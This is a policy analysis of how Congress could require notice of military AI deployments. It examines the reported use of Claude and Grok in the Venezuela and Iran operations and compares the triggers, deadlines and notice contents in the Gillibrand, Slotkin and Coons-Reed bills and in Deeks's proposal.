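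*Report 20260105A* (Reiss Center on Law and Security, 2026), a database entry for a War Powers report, quotes the report's main passages. These describe "targeted and limited military strikes" in Venezuela, state that forces were needed to help arrest Maduro and his wife, and cite the president's constitutional powers. None of the quoted passages mentions AI. The entry records no classified annex and no estimate of scope or duration, although the War Powers Resolution requires such an estimate.

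The public heard about Claude on February 13, almost six weeks after the Venezuela raid, when the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that the military had used it in the raid through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir. Reuters' *US used Anthropic’s Claude during the Venezuela raid, WSJ reports* (2026) notes that the agency could not immediately verify the account. *US Military Used Anthropic’s AI Model Claude in Venezuela Raid, Report Says* (Christou, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to comment beyond saying that any use had to comply with its policies.

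Anthropic may not have known either. According to Scientific American, one of its executives asked Palantir whether the military had used Claude in the raid, and the question alarmed the Pentagon. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *The Cost of Conscience* (2026), citing Axios, describes the inquiry as raising concerns about Claude's part in planning and carrying out the operation, but Anthropic disputes that it meant to express disapproval. No public account specifies which tasks Claude performed.

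The public passages of the 48-hour report did not mention the AI, and the law did not require the report to do so. Officials may have said more in a classified briefing. But even a report that named Claude would have reached Congress late in the deployment. Palantir and Anthropic had announced in November 2024, 14 months before the raid, that they were bringing Claude to classified networks. A committee that first learned of the model through the raid would not have known how analysts and planners had already used it.

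### The Iran campaign

The Iran strikes began on February 28, 2026, and the White House (2026) sent its War Powers report on March 2. The report lists the kinds of target, including missile sites, air defences and command centres. It describes the operation as planned in a way "designed to minimize civilian casualties" but does not mention the tools the planners used. According to CSIS, the Maven system helped US forces strike about ten times as many targets in the first 24 hours as they could have before they had it. A legislator could not have learned from the report that the method of planning had changed so much.

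Press reports soon supplied some of the missing information. *Trump's strike on Iran and the new breed of AI wars* (Angelo, 2026) cited a Wall Street Journal report that the military had used Claude in the attack. The Soufan Center (2026), a security research group, described the use as operational planning and noted that the administration had blacklisted Anthropic hours before.

Stanley's sworn statement crediting Grok came on June 15, fifteen weeks after the first strikes. The Justice Department filed it in an air pollution case that the civil rights group NAACP had brought against xAI over 27 gas turbines in Mississippi that power its data centres. The government wanted the court to dismiss the suit, partly on national security grounds. The most detailed official account of a frontier model's part in the war therefore comes from a dispute over permits, in which the government had a reason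 to stress how much Grok mattered.

The reports about Claude and the statement about Grok are hard to reconcile. Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026) appeared on February 23, five days before the war, and described Claude as the only model available on those systems until then. CSIS wrote after the war had begun that Claude had powered Maven's language-model functions "to date". Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering, has said that connecting a new model to classified systems takes a lot of work. As quoted in eWeek's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Helped Direct 2,000 US Strikes in Iran*, Stanley stated that Maven had "enabled" the strikes on 2,000 targets in 96 hours, and he credited Grok with making operations more efficient. That wording leaves open the possibility that Maven ran both models. The timing makes it seem doubtful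 that Grok played a large role in those first four days, but the public evidence does not settle the question.

A notice sent when each model went into Maven would have answered this basic question. So would a line in the War Powers report naming any AI system that planners had relied on. Adding that line would take little work, and it may be the easiest reform for Congress to agree on. But it would cover only operations that officials must already report. A model could be used in intelligence analysis for months without the committees knowing, and they would learn of it only after it had contributed to a use of force.

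### A model whose job changes

A simplified case helps to compare the alternatives. Suppose a US military command makes a frontier model available on a classified network on January 1, and its analysts use the model to summarise intelligence reports. In early April, an analyst builds an assistant that reads the summaries and lists buildings worth attacking, with reasons. Officers start nominating targets from the list, though a commander still approves every strike. In early July, a newer version from the developer replaces the model, and the assistant works as before.

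A duty triggered by a new model would require a notice in January. It would require another in July if the law counted a new version as a new model. The law would have to specify this, because developers do not use version numbers consistently. A big advantage of this trigger is that someone has to install the model, so there is a date and a responsible official. It would also produce few notices about new suppliers. Claude was the only frontier model on the classified networks until early 2026, and CSIS counts three more companies that have since reached agreements to supply them. But this trigger would not require a notice in April, when the model starts to influence who might be killed.

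How AI is used is a better guide to danger. If the law required a notice when officials put AI to a new kind of use, what happened in April would count. The House defence bill offers a possible list of uses. It would have the Pentagon write rules for AI in "operational planning, target development, weaponeering, or engagement recommendation", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. (Weaponeering means choosing the munition for a target.) Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told the magazine that this would be a "big change", because planners now ask AI what to attack, with what, and in what order. The clause covers policy rather than notices, but Congress could use the same list for a notice requirement.

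An application trigger depends on someone recognising the new application, which can be difficult. Just Security points to a range of uses between the harmless and the obviously lethal. An analyst who uses AI to search satellite images and then checks the results raises few worries. Target nomination and "pattern-of-life" analysis, which maps a person's habits and movements, raise more, but most of the Senate bills place their safeguards at the decision to strike, which comes much later. In the hypothetical case, the change may have come before April. An analyst might have asked the model in February which buildings in a summary looked most important. A workable law might have to use an administrator's action as the trigger, such as giving the model access to the target database, because that leaves a record and requires approval.

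Congress could also tie the notice to the mission, requiring officials to report each operation in which they used a model. This option is the closest to existing law, and it would have covered both the Maduro raid and the Iran campaign. In the hypothetical case, the first notice would probably come with the first strike after April. If the summaries had been misleading since January, the committees would have lost three months to ask about them. The July replacement would not require a notice unless a reportable operation followed, and even then the report might not mention that the model was new.

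The remaining option is to require notice of any significant change in the model, the application or the mission. In principle this covers the changes in both April and July. However, a committee would need an earlier notice about the model to understand what a change to it means. This option also leaves officials to judge what is significant, as the covert action statute does. The April change should qualify on any fair reading. The July replacement is more doubtful, because a newer version may be better on average but worse at an important task, such as telling a clinic from a barracks. An official who has seen only the average may regard the replacement as routine maintenance.

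### Deeks's risk threshold

Applying all of these triggers to every use of AI in the department would be unmanageable, so the law also needs a way to pick out the serious uses. Deeks proposes a general test that would cover tools that pose a significant risk of loss of life. It would also cover tools whose existence or use, if disclosed without permission, could foreseeably do serious damage to US diplomatic or military relations.

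Most of her examples are of systems acting autonomously, such as one that could start an armed conflict or use force. But she also includes tools that lead directly to decisions to detain or prosecute people, and the test does not mention autonomy. A model that nominates targets for a human commander would seem to meet it, since a wrong nomination can kill people even when somebody approves it. A government lawyer might reply that the commander creates the risk, not the model. That argument gets weaker as the list of targets grows and the commander has less time to check each one.

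The second half of the test covers secret work that involves no violence. If the model in the hypothetical case were summarising an ally's private diplomatic messages, exposure could do serious harm, and Deeks's framework would apply in January. Oddly, once newspapers have reported that the military uses a model, further disclosure may do little extra damage, so that model would fall under the law only if it endangered lives.

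Deeks also proposes creating the dated event that is missing. Before authorising a high-risk tool, the president would have to sign an "AI Determination" that describes the tool, names the agencies that may use it, and concludes that its use is lawful, necessary for national security and worth the risk. A notice to Congress would follow the signature. If that proved too burdensome, she suggests, cabinet members could sign for their own agencies. This works well for a tool that officials design as a weapon or a spying system from the outset, but less well for an assistant that an analyst put together in April, because nobody would think of sending it to the president.

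### The Gillibrand bill's categories

Senator Gillibrand's bill uses a list where Deeks uses a test. The U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026) would give the defence secretary 180 days to set up a process for designating categories of AI application as "high-consequence". The secretary would have to include:

- choosing targets for a nuclear weapon, or launching or detonating one;
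- supporting decisions on lethal targeting, including by combining intelligence or recommending targets;
- supporting cyber operations likely to have effects outside the department's own systems;
- autonomous weapons, including those that a human supervises;
- certain analysis of people inside the United States;
- anything else that the secretary designates as posing a material risk of death, serious injury, unlawful force or other listed harms if it fails or someone misuses it.

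Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association called the bill "ambitious" in Responsible Statecraft's *Lawmakers pump brakes on military AI*, partly because it identifies such categories. A list is easier to apply than a judgment about risk. The second item plainly describes what the model in the hypothetical case does from April, and it might also cover the model's use in January if the summaries go to officers who choose targets.

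The bill's definition of a high-consequence application mentions "mission-critical logistics" and decision support in time-sensitive operations, but neither is among the categories that the secretary must designate. The department could argue that they count only if the secretary chooses to add them. The bill also covers only the Department of Defense, so it would not apply to the CIA, whereas Deeks's framework is meant for intelligence agencies as well.

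The notice depends on "operational deployment", which the bill defines as the use of an AI system in support of a real military mission, contingency or activity. Making a model available on a network would not be enough. The definition excludes "testing, training, evaluation, or experimentation conducted in a controlled environment". The exclusion is sensible because engineers should be able to try a model on old data without writing to Congress, but its boundary is uncertain. If "controlled environment" applies only to experimentation, any use the department calls training is exempt, wherever it takes place. A trial on live intelligence ought to count as operational, but a command that wanted to avoid a notice could call it an evaluation.

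Large exercises would presumably be exempt on either reading, even though they can reveal a good deal about later operations. In the Army's Scarlet Dragon exercises of 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 staff during the Iraq war, according to an assessment quoted by CSIS. Legislators who knew of that result would have had a fair idea of how the Iran campaign might look.

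The bigger problem is that the duty to notify, read literally, applies once per category. The secretary must notify the two armed services committees of the "initial operational deployment of a category" of high-consequence application. After the department has told Congress that it uses AI to recommend targets, it could put more systems to the same use, or replace the model in any of them, without another notice.

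The department might not owe even the first notice. The military has used Maven in targeting since at least 2019, so the department could argue that the initial deployment in that category happened years before the bill. It may be able to argue the same for cyber operations and autonomous weapons. Notice would then be required only for categories in which nobody had started to use AI.

In the rest of the section, though, the drafters clearly had individual systems in mind. The notice must describe "the application", its missions and its testing, which makes little sense for a whole category, and a senior official must approve each high-consequence application before its operational deployment. The drafters may have meant the notice to follow each approval. But as the text stands, an undersecretary could approve ten applications in a category and notify Congress of one or none. The committees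 would then have to rely on an annual briefing about how the department was carrying out the section. A new model inside an approved application might not need new approval either, because the bill defines an application as a use of AI and the use would be the same.

The bill's separate duty to report incidents might fill a little of the gap, because a new version with much greater hacking ability could count as an incident. A better remedy would be to change the trigger for notification to the initial operational deployment of each application, and of any materially different model within it.

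The table applies each trigger to the hypothetical case.

| Trigger | January: the model summarises intelligence | April: officers nominate targets from its list | July: a newer version replaces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model | Notice | No notice | Notice, if a version counts as a model |
| New application | Only if the law lists intelligence summaries | Notice | No notice |
| Mission | Only with a reportable operation | Notice with each reportable operation | No separate notice |
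| Significant change | No notice, as there is no earlier one to build on | Notice | Only if officials judge the change significant |
| Deeks's threshold | Only if exposure would do serious damage | Notice, because of the risk to life | Only if officials judge the change significant |
| Gillibrand bill, read literally | Only if the use is the first in its category | Only if the use is the first in its category | No notice |

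### The danger of too many notices

One objection to a broader trigger is that it would overwhelm the committees with notices. They have so few expert staff that they could easily miss an important notice among hundreds of trivial ones. An agency that wanted to hide a deployment might even report everything so that the committees would overlook it.

The number of notices depends on what the law counts as a deployment. CSIS estimates that Maven has roughly 80,000 users, based on a reported 20,000 in May 2025 and Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. If one user in a hundred built an assistant related to targeting, and each assistant counted as an application, the committees would receive 800 notices about a single platform. If each strike counted, there would be too many notices for any committee to read. The monitoring group Airwars found that US and Israeli forces hit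 17,000 targets in Iran over 40 days, or 425 a day, though the American share was smaller. The Gillibrand bill, by contrast, lists five specific categories and a catch-all, so read literally it might produce half a dozen notices in total, too few for Congress to have learned from them which model was running in Maven when the Iran war began.

The number of notices could fall between these figures if the department treated a platform such as Maven as one system and sent one notice for each high-consequence use of it, and another when it replaced the model behind that use. In the hypothetical case, this would mean two notices in six months, one in April and one in July. For Maven in 2026, it might have meant a notice that Grok was joining or replacing Claude in targeting, and perhaps a few more as other suppliers arrived. Minor updates could go into a periodic list.

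Some officers worry more about delay than about paperwork. Bill Bender, a retired general and former chief information officer of the Air Force, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that AI in mission planning "begs for legislative oversight, at a minimum", but that controls should not constrain the technology unnecessarily. His concern applies less to a notice than to a ban or a testing requirement, because the department can keep using the system after sending the notice.

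Roberto González, an anthropologist who studies military technology, is sceptical for a different reason. He asked Responsible Statecraft what the bill would achieve if an enthusiast for military AI such as Emil Michael could approve high-consequence applications. The same doubt applies to the triggers for notification, since the department decides which uses belong in a category and has an incentive to read the categories narrowly. Klare, who thinks the bill's exceptions are strict, conceded that they would not stop a Pentagon determined to evade Congress.

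Even willing officials can report only what they know about. The Gillibrand bill requires logs and continuous monitoring for applications that go through its approval process, but the assistant in the hypothetical case never went through it. The analyst built the assistant on a model that the command had installed for summaries. Unless someone was already checking how people used that model, officials might not learn that the assistant was nominating targets until they investigated a bad strike.

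## When notice should be given

Congress can ask to be notified before a deployment begins, within a set time afterwards, or in a regular report that covers many deployments. The timing affects what a committee can do with the information.

### What a committee can do with the information

With prior notice, a committee can object while officials can still change their plans easily. Its members can demand a briefing, write to the secretary or threaten the programme's funding. For example, in early tests of Maven, the system correctly identified tanks 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy fell to 30% in snow, according to Just Security. A committee that saw those figures before a winter deployment could ask the department to wait, but by spring it could only ask who had known about them.

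Prior notice can go out of date because it describes what officials expect to happen. If a command says in December that its analysts will use a model to summarise intelligence, that may be true in January but badly incomplete by April.

A notice sent afterwards can describe what people have done, which makes it a better starting point for an investigation. The committee can ask for the logs and question the operators while they still remember the details. But by then the forces may depend on the system, and any early harm will already have happened. If the military had started using a model for targeting on the first day of the Iran campaign, a notice due within 48 hours could have arrived after the military had chosen more than 1,000 targets, and one due within five days could have arrived after 2,000 strikes.

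Periodic reports are too slow for either purpose, but they can show a committee trends, such as a rise in the number of commands that use AI to nominate targets. The House authorisation bill requires a report twice a year on the department's policy for autonomous and AI-enabled systems. The House also adopted an amendment by Representative André Carson that would have the department publish an unclassified summary of each report where practicable, according to the House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800*, a list of floor amendments. A report on policy need not list the systems in use, so the committees might have to ask for the numbers that would reveal a trend.

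### The deadlines in the bills

Of the main proposals, only Gillibrand's bill has a prior-notice rule that could cover a frontier model used in planning. Under the U.S. Senate text, the secretary must notify the two armed services committees at least 15 days before the "initial operational deployment of a category" of high-consequence application. If the secretary determines that there are "extraordinary circumstances affecting the national security of the United States", the notice may instead come up to 48 hours after that deployment, but it must include a statement of the circumstances that made the delay necessary.

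The wording of this exception is broad enough to cover an emergency unrelated to secrecy, as long as the secretary considers it extraordinary. Just Security describes the exception more narrowly, as one for cases in which immediate disclosure could jeopardise national security.

The committees could not block the deployment during the 15 days, and Congress could hardly pass a law in that time. Even the bill's fast procedure for approving certain autonomous weapons gives a committee 20 days to consider a resolution before the full chamber can take it up. The committees could therefore use the 15 days mainly for questions and persuasion.

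The bill is stricter about autonomous weapons. It bans most of them. For those it permits, the secretary must send the defence committees a certification at least 30 days before fielding, even in an emergency. The department can field a banned weapon only if Congress enacts a joint resolution naming it.

Slotkin's bill relies on notice after a decision. The U.S. Senate's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (2026) would let the secretary waive its ban on autonomous weapons that use lethal force without appropriate human judgment. The secretary would have to notify Congress within five days of:

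- issuing a waiver for the weapon's formal development;
- issuing a waiver for its fielding;
- modifying the system so that its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those already covered.

The proposed deadline would be much shorter than the 30 days current law allows for notice of a waiver. Developing a weapon usually takes months or years, so a notice sent five days after a development waiver could reach the committees long before anyone uses the weapon. Notice of a fielding waiver might come before or after first use, depending on how quickly the forces act on the waiver.

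The drafting is unclear about whether the secretary must submit a certification before issuing a waiver. He may issue one "if" he certifies to the defence committees that extraordinary circumstances require it and that the system errs no more often than trained humans, which seems to require certification first. But a later paragraph gives him five days after the waiver to submit the certification.

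A House proposal with the same five-day deadline lasted only a week. Representative Tom Barrett, a Michigan Republican, drafted it as a floor amendment, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). The June 16 version restricted AI in offensive autonomous weapons but let the secretary waive the restriction because of an "imminent threat", with notice to Congress within five days. The revised House text of June 23 kept the restriction but dropped the waiver and the notice. The Senate authorisation bill did much the same with Slotkin's proposal. Removing the waiver makes the ban stronger on paper, but it leaves Congress with no procedure for learning of exceptions if the department interprets "appropriate levels of human judgment" loosely.

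### Notify and wait for an objection

Coons and Reed would let Congress stop a deployment. The U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), their bill, exempts a weapon that no human operator continuously monitors from its policy and review requirements if three conditions hold:

- The secretary has reviewed the weapon and found it safer and more reliable for its intended use than verified alternatives under continuous human supervision.
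- The secretary has notified the defence committees of the intended use.
- No defence committee has objected within 30 days of the notice.

In the bill, continuous human supervision is a feature of the alternatives to the exempt weapons, but Just Security attributes it to the exempt weapons themselves. The clause is in fact a way to approve weapons that people don't supervise continuously.

Any one of the four committees could refuse the exemption, which gives Congress a stronger role here than in any other notice clause. But a committee that doesn't refuse within 30 days is treated as agreeing. The 30 days run from the date of the notice and include recesses, so if a notice were sent at the start of August, the period could end before most members were back in Washington.

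The committee's power to object may also be unconstitutional. In INS v. Chadha (1983), the Supreme Court held that one chamber of Congress cannot overrule an executive decision by itself, and a single committee has an even weaker claim to that power. An administration might therefore send the notice and treat any objection as advice. If a court struck down the power to object, it would also have to decide whether the exemption could stand alone.

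The clause covers only weapon systems, so the department would not need it to deploy a chatbot that recommends targets. Liang reports that the Senate authorisation text largely follows the Coons-Reed bill, but the clause does not appear in Just Security's summary of that text.

### The argument for telling Congress first

The argument for prior notice assumes that a deployment is planned, so officials have time to report it. This is usually true of a new model on a classified network. Palantir and Anthropic announced that they were bringing Claude to such networks 14 months before the Maduro raid. Gillibrand's bill would also require testing, a legal review and operator training before a senior official could approve a high-consequence application. If officials sent the notice once they had test results to summarise, they could finish the legal review and training during the 15-day wait,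 which would then add no delay.

The premise is weaker in a crisis. News of the agreement to put Grok on classified systems came five days before the Iran war. A 15-day wait starting on the day of the news would have kept Grok out of targeting until March 10. The department could have sent a notice during negotiations, but only if it already knew that it wanted the model for targeting. An analyst who builds an assistant in an afternoon also has not planned it far enough ahead to allow for advance notice.

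The argument's other premise is that a system is hard to withdraw once it has become part of operations. The best evidence is the military's reported use of Claude against Iran hours after the administration blacklisted Anthropic. If forces could not immediately stop using a model on the president's orders, they are unlikely to do so at a committee's request.

Yet the Marine Corps dropped Claude from Maven the following month and kept Maven. That suggests forces can replace a model fairly quickly but would find it much harder to stop using AI for a task. So this premise supports prior notice of a new use better than prior notice of a new model for an existing use.

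The case for giving notice first also depends on whether the committees' chance to object is worth the delay. Supporters of rapid adoption dispute that it is. Defense One's *New bill aims to regulate military uses of AI* notes that an executive order from Trump, issued on the day Gillibrand announced her bill, urged the rapid use of AI against every threat to the country. Some advocates of oversight also worry about moving too slowly. Coons and Reed (2026), in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Defense Act of 2026*, a summary of their bill, warn that failing to field AI rapidly could cede a decisive advantage to China and Russia, though they add that speed must be matched with care.

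Delay can also lead to deaths if the new system is better than tired officers at telling a clinic from a barracks. But officials can't know that it is better unless they have tested it, and once they have, they are probably ready to write the notice.

### Emergencies and weekly updates

The 15-day wait need not delay urgent cyber defence. Suppose an intruder is moving through a Pentagon network, and the defenders want to use a new model to find the flaw and write a patch. They would not need to give notice, because patching the department's own network falls outside Gillibrand's cyber category. Using the model to disable the intruder's server in another country would fall within the category, but the defenders could act at once and the secretary could notify the committees within 48 hours.

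The objection is therefore weak against Gillibrand's 15-day rule but stronger against her 30-day certification for autonomous weapons, which has no emergency exception. A base facing a new kind of drone attack could not field a new automatic defence for a month, unless the department had already certified one.

Software updates are a more serious problem. If a developer released a new version every week and each one had to wait 15 days, two newer versions would be in the queue by the time the first went into service. The committees would get 52 notices a year about one model, and forces would go on using software with known security flaws. By contrast, the House authorisation bill includes a framework to speed up the security authorisation and deployment of AI models, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*.

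Slotkin's rule for modifications handles this better. Officials may install an update first, and must notify Congress within five days only if it substantially changes the system. A frontier model would need its own version of that test, because an update can leave the mission and targets unchanged and still alter which buildings the model recommends. Officials could compare each version with the last on a fixed set of targeting problems and send a notice if the results differed by more than an agreed amount. A quarterly list would be enough for routine updates.

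It makes sense to notify oversight bodies before a new high-consequence use of AI begins, and within a few days of a substantial change to the model it uses.

### Secrecy and the president's powers

Officials often resist telling Congress about an operation in advance because a leak could get people killed. Notice of an AI deployment is less dangerous, since it need not include a date, a place or a target's name. Companies have sometimes publicised such deployments themselves, as Palantir and Anthropic did with Claude.

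Some notices would still be sensitive. An enemy who learned that a particular model was sorting drone footage could study its public version for weaknesses and paint vehicles to fool it. For such cases, the covert action statute allows telling fewer people instead of delaying notice. Gillibrand's bill lacks this option. The secretary must tell both armed services committees, either 15 days before or up to 48 hours after, and an official who fears a leak has good reason to choose the later date.

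Presidents also claim a constitutional power to decide when Congress learns of sensitive operations. In 1989 George H. W. Bush told the Senate intelligence committee that if he did not give notice of a covert action beforehand, he expected to give it within a few days, but he reserved a constitutional right to wait longer.

A government can fail to give notice even when a statute sets a firm deadline, as Barack Obama's administration did in 2014. Congress had required 30 days' notice before the defence secretary transferred any detainee from Guantánamo Bay. On May 31, the administration exchanged five Taliban detainees for a captured American soldier, Bowe Bergdahl, without giving that notice. It argued that waiting would have endangered Bergdahl and interfered with the president's duty to protect American lives. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive for Congress,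 concluded in August, nearly three months after the detainees arrived in Qatar, that the Pentagon had broken the law.

The president's argument would be weaker for most AI deployments. The Constitution gives Congress the power to fund the armed forces and make rules for them, and choosing software for a military network looks more like equipping a force than commanding it in battle. An administration would have a better case if a commander wanted to put a model to a new use during a war. Gillibrand's 48-hour exception would let the president act in that situation without claiming a right to ignore the statute.

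### The hypothetical case on a calendar

The hypothetical command can show how much difference the deadlines make. Suppose the analyst finishes the target-listing assistant on April 6 and an administrator notices it the same day. The new version of the model arrives on July 6. To compare timing alone, assume the law requires a notice for each high-consequence application and for each materially different model behind it, and that officials take all the time allowed. (Gillibrand's bill, read literally, might require none of these notices.) The annual report is due on January 31, the date in the Coons-Reed bill.

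| Date | 15 days before | Within 48 hours after | Within five days after | Annual report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 6 | Committees know of the assistant; officers wait | Officers use it; committees know nothing | Officers use it; committees know nothing | Officers use it; committees know nothing |
| April 8 | Officers still wait | Committees learn of it | Committees know nothing | Committees know nothing |
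| April 11 | Officers still wait | Committees know | Committees learn of it | Committees know nothing |
| April 21 | Officers start using it | Committees know | Committees know | Committees know nothing |
| July 6 | Committees know of the new version; officers keep the old one | Officers use the new version; committees know only of the old one | Officers use the new version; committees know only of the old one | Committees know nothing |
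| July 11 | Officers keep the old version | Committees have known of the new version since July 8 | Committees learn of the new version | Committees know nothing |
| July 21 | Officers switch to the new version | Committees know | Committees know | Committees know nothing |
| January 31 | Committees know | Committees know | Committees know | Committees learn of both changes |

In April, the committees learn of the assistant only two days earlier under the 15-day rule than under the 48-hour rule. The 15-day rule has a larger effect on officers, who cannot use the assistant during those 15 days. Requiring prior notice therefore delays a deployment that nobody has planned. If a deployment were planned months ahead, the committees would be informed earlier without delaying the forces.

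Suppose that on April 9 officers attack a building on the list, and it turns out to be a clinic. Under the 48-hour rule, the committees heard about the assistant the day before, so they know what to ask, though they had little chance to prevent the strike. Under the five-day rule, they hear about the assistant two days after the strike. Under the 15-day rule, the officers would not yet have been using the list, although they might have hit the clinic anyway using older methods. With only an annual report, the committees learn of the assistant 300 days after its first use, when the version of the model that listed the clinic has been out of service for more than six months.

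A 30-day rule like the Coons-Reed one would keep the assistant out of use until May 6, and any one committee could extend the wait. That might be reasonable for a weapon that can fire by itself. If the same wait applied to an assistant that produces a list for a commander to check, the department would probably respond by calling the assistant a summarising tool.

### When the exception becomes the rule

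The assistant's designers would have an easy way around the 15-day wait. In April, the command could cite fighting near its area as an extraordinary circumstance, start at once and notify the committees on April 8. In July, it could cite a security flaw in the old version. Other commands would notice that nobody had objected and copy the wording. Within a year or two, that wording might appear in almost every notice, which would in practice replace the 15-day wait with a 48-hour rule.

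Little in Gillibrand's text would prevent this. It does not define extraordinary circumstances, limit how often the secretary can cite them, or require that they be new. If competition with China and Russia is an extraordinary circumstance, the exception will apply for decades. The bill also doesn't require the secretary to decide personally, as Slotkin's waiver clause does, so he could presumably leave the decision to a deputy.

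The Coons-Reed bill has an even looser exception. An undersecretary may temporarily waive the updated legal review required before a system is fielded if the department is deploying it in response to "real-world conflict" or for a "compelling national interest". The clause requires no separate notice to Congress, so the committees might not hear of a waiver until the annual report, or at all.

Arms sales provide a precedent. The Arms Export Control Act requires notice to Congress 15 or 30 days before most large sales, depending on the buyer, but lets the president skip the wait by declaring an emergency. In May 2019, the Trump administration declared an emergency for 22 sales, mostly to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, some of which members of Congress were holding up. The Biden administration used the exception twice in December 2023 for ammunition for Israel. Most sales still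 go through the normal process, but administrations have used the exception for contentious sales, where the waiting period matters most.

Congress could make an AI exception harder to abuse by requiring the secretary to sign each statement personally and explain what had changed in the previous 15 days, so that a standing threat alone would not justify using the exception. The annual briefing in Gillibrand's bill could also include the number of late notices and their share of the total, so that the committees could see whether the exception was being used more often.

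If an office kept sending late notices without a good reason, Congress would need some way to put pressure on its officials. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, points out that the Senate authorisation bill restricts some officials' travel until they meet set objectives. Congress could impose a similar restriction on the office, a modest penalty that would give it a reason to start the paperwork earlier.

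## What a notice should contain

A notice should let legislators judge whether the deployment is lawful, whether anyone has tested the system for the job it will do, and whether anyone can control it. A notice could arrive 15 days early and still lack the information they need. Under the existing laws on sensitive military and cyber operations, the defence secretary writes the procedures that determine the contents. Gillibrand's bill and Deeks's proposal each list what a notice should contain, but the lists overlap little.

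### The two lists

The U.S. Senate text of Gillibrand's bill requires five items, plus anything else the secretary considers appropriate. Deeks wants five elements in the "AI Determination" that the president would sign before authorising a high-risk tool.

| Subject | Gillibrand's notice | Deeks's determination |
|---|---|---|
| The system | A description of the application | A brief description of the tool |
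| Purpose | Missions, operating environment and, "as appropriate", the targets or decisions involved | A conclusion that the tool is necessary to promote national security |
| Testing | A summary of the testing conducted | Nothing |
| Safeguards | Key safeguards, limitations and fallback procedures | Nothing |
| Responsibility | The accountable decision-makers and the operators | The authorised agencies |
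| Legality | Nothing | A conclusion that using the tool would not violate the Constitution or US law |
| Risk | Nothing beyond the limitations | A conclusion that the benefits outweigh the risks |

Gillibrand's list is the more practical, but officials could satisfy most of it with very little information. The bill defines an application as a use of AI, so they could describe the use without identifying the model. If the department had done hardly any testing, it could summarise that accurately in one sentence. The notice need not include the results or the testers' identities, although who does the testing matters a good deal. The Pentagon has an independent office for operational testing, but Liang reports that this year's budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds. If that office can't do the work, the results may come from the developer or from the command that wants the system.

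The clause on accountable people has a similar weakness. A list of operators would be useless for a platform with tens of thousands of users, so the department would presumably name posts and units. The *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026 Section-by-Section Analysis* (2026), from Senator Gillibrand's office, describes a requirement that each high-consequence system have an accountable person or an "accountable chain of decision-makers". A chain could run from a watch officer to the secretary, but the committees mainly need to know who can switch the system off.

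The department's own files would contain better information than the notice. Before a senior official approves a high-consequence application, the department must complete a legal review, document the known failure modes and assumptions, and establish how operators can shut the system down and when they must do so. The notice need not include the legal review, and officials could cover the rest in a line about limitations and safeguards.

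The U.S. Senate text requires much more for the few autonomous weapons that the bill permits. The certification sent to Congress must summarise the legal review, give the approved limits on time, place and conditions of use, explain how operators can intervene, and list any substantial changes since the last certification. Congress would therefore receive more information about an automatic gun that protects a base from missiles than about a model that recommends hundreds of buildings to bomb. It could fix this by requiring the same items for both.

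Deeks's list covers legality, but it consists mostly of conclusions. A president could declare a tool lawful, necessary and worth the risk without giving any test results. The list also doesn't separately mention the law of armed conflict, the body of law that matters most for a targeting tool. Gillibrand's bill handles this better when the secretary asks Congress to allow an autonomous weapon that the bill would otherwise ban. The department's general counsel must then explain in writing how the weapon will distinguish civilians from fighters and avoid disproportionate harm.

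The president's signature is the stronger part of Deeks's proposal, because senior policymakers and lawyers would have a chance to debate a tool before the president approved it. Several administrations have had lawyers from different agencies review draft covert action findings together, and she expects a similar group to form for AI. A president who had signed could hardly blame a subordinate later. Gillibrand's bill sets the minimum rank lower, at under secretary or vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. That seems senior enough for an assistant that one command uses, since a president who had to sign such papers every week would soon stop reading them.

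### What both lists leave out

Every notice should include the model's name and version, which neither list expressly requires. The name alone would settle which model was running in Maven when the Iran campaign began. The committees would also need the name to make sense of later reports. Gillibrand's bill requires an incident report to identify the affected model, but the committees could not work out which missions that model was supporting unless the deployment notices had named it.

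A notice should state the model's version because test results apply only to the version tested. A law would have to define what counts as a new version. In June, Representative Valerie Foushee offered an amendment that separates a "material capability enhancement" from routine fine-tuning, according to the text published by the U.S. House of Representatives. Her definition covers significant increases in capability, so it would miss an update that made a model worse at recognising clinics.

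U.S. Senator Adam Schiff's bill, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, has a better test. Much like Slotkin's rule for modifications, it requires a new review of a weapon that has changed materially, whether or not the change is an improvement. Unfortunately, the bill exempts systems that only identify potential targets, so the target-listing assistant in the hypothetical case would escape this review.

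The notice should also name the developer and any company that has built software around the model, since these companies may know about flaws that the department has not found. They could also misrepresent how well their systems work, a warning from Deeks that Patel (2025) quotes in *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI*, a review of Deeks's book. The notice should therefore state who produced each test result.

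Officials may soon be able to name an AI system's components in a notice with no extra effort. Section 1652 of the U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), the pending defence authorisation bill, is headed "Artificial intelligence functional bill of materials". A bill of materials is normally a list of a product's components. If the department had to keep one for each AI system, officials could copy the names into the notice.

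Access to tools and data can make a fairly harmless model dangerous. A model that can only read intelligence summaries may mislead the analyst using it. If it can also write to the target database, its mistakes may reach officers who don't know a model was involved. The notice should list the databases and software the model can use and specify whether it can change anything in them. It should also give the age of the data, which may have mattered in the Minab strike.

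Patel asks whether Congress would also need to see these systems' training data, or at least an inventory of it. That seems excessive for a notice. Developers train frontier models on enormous quantities of text, and a committee can ask about the data later if a model turns out to have a particular bias.

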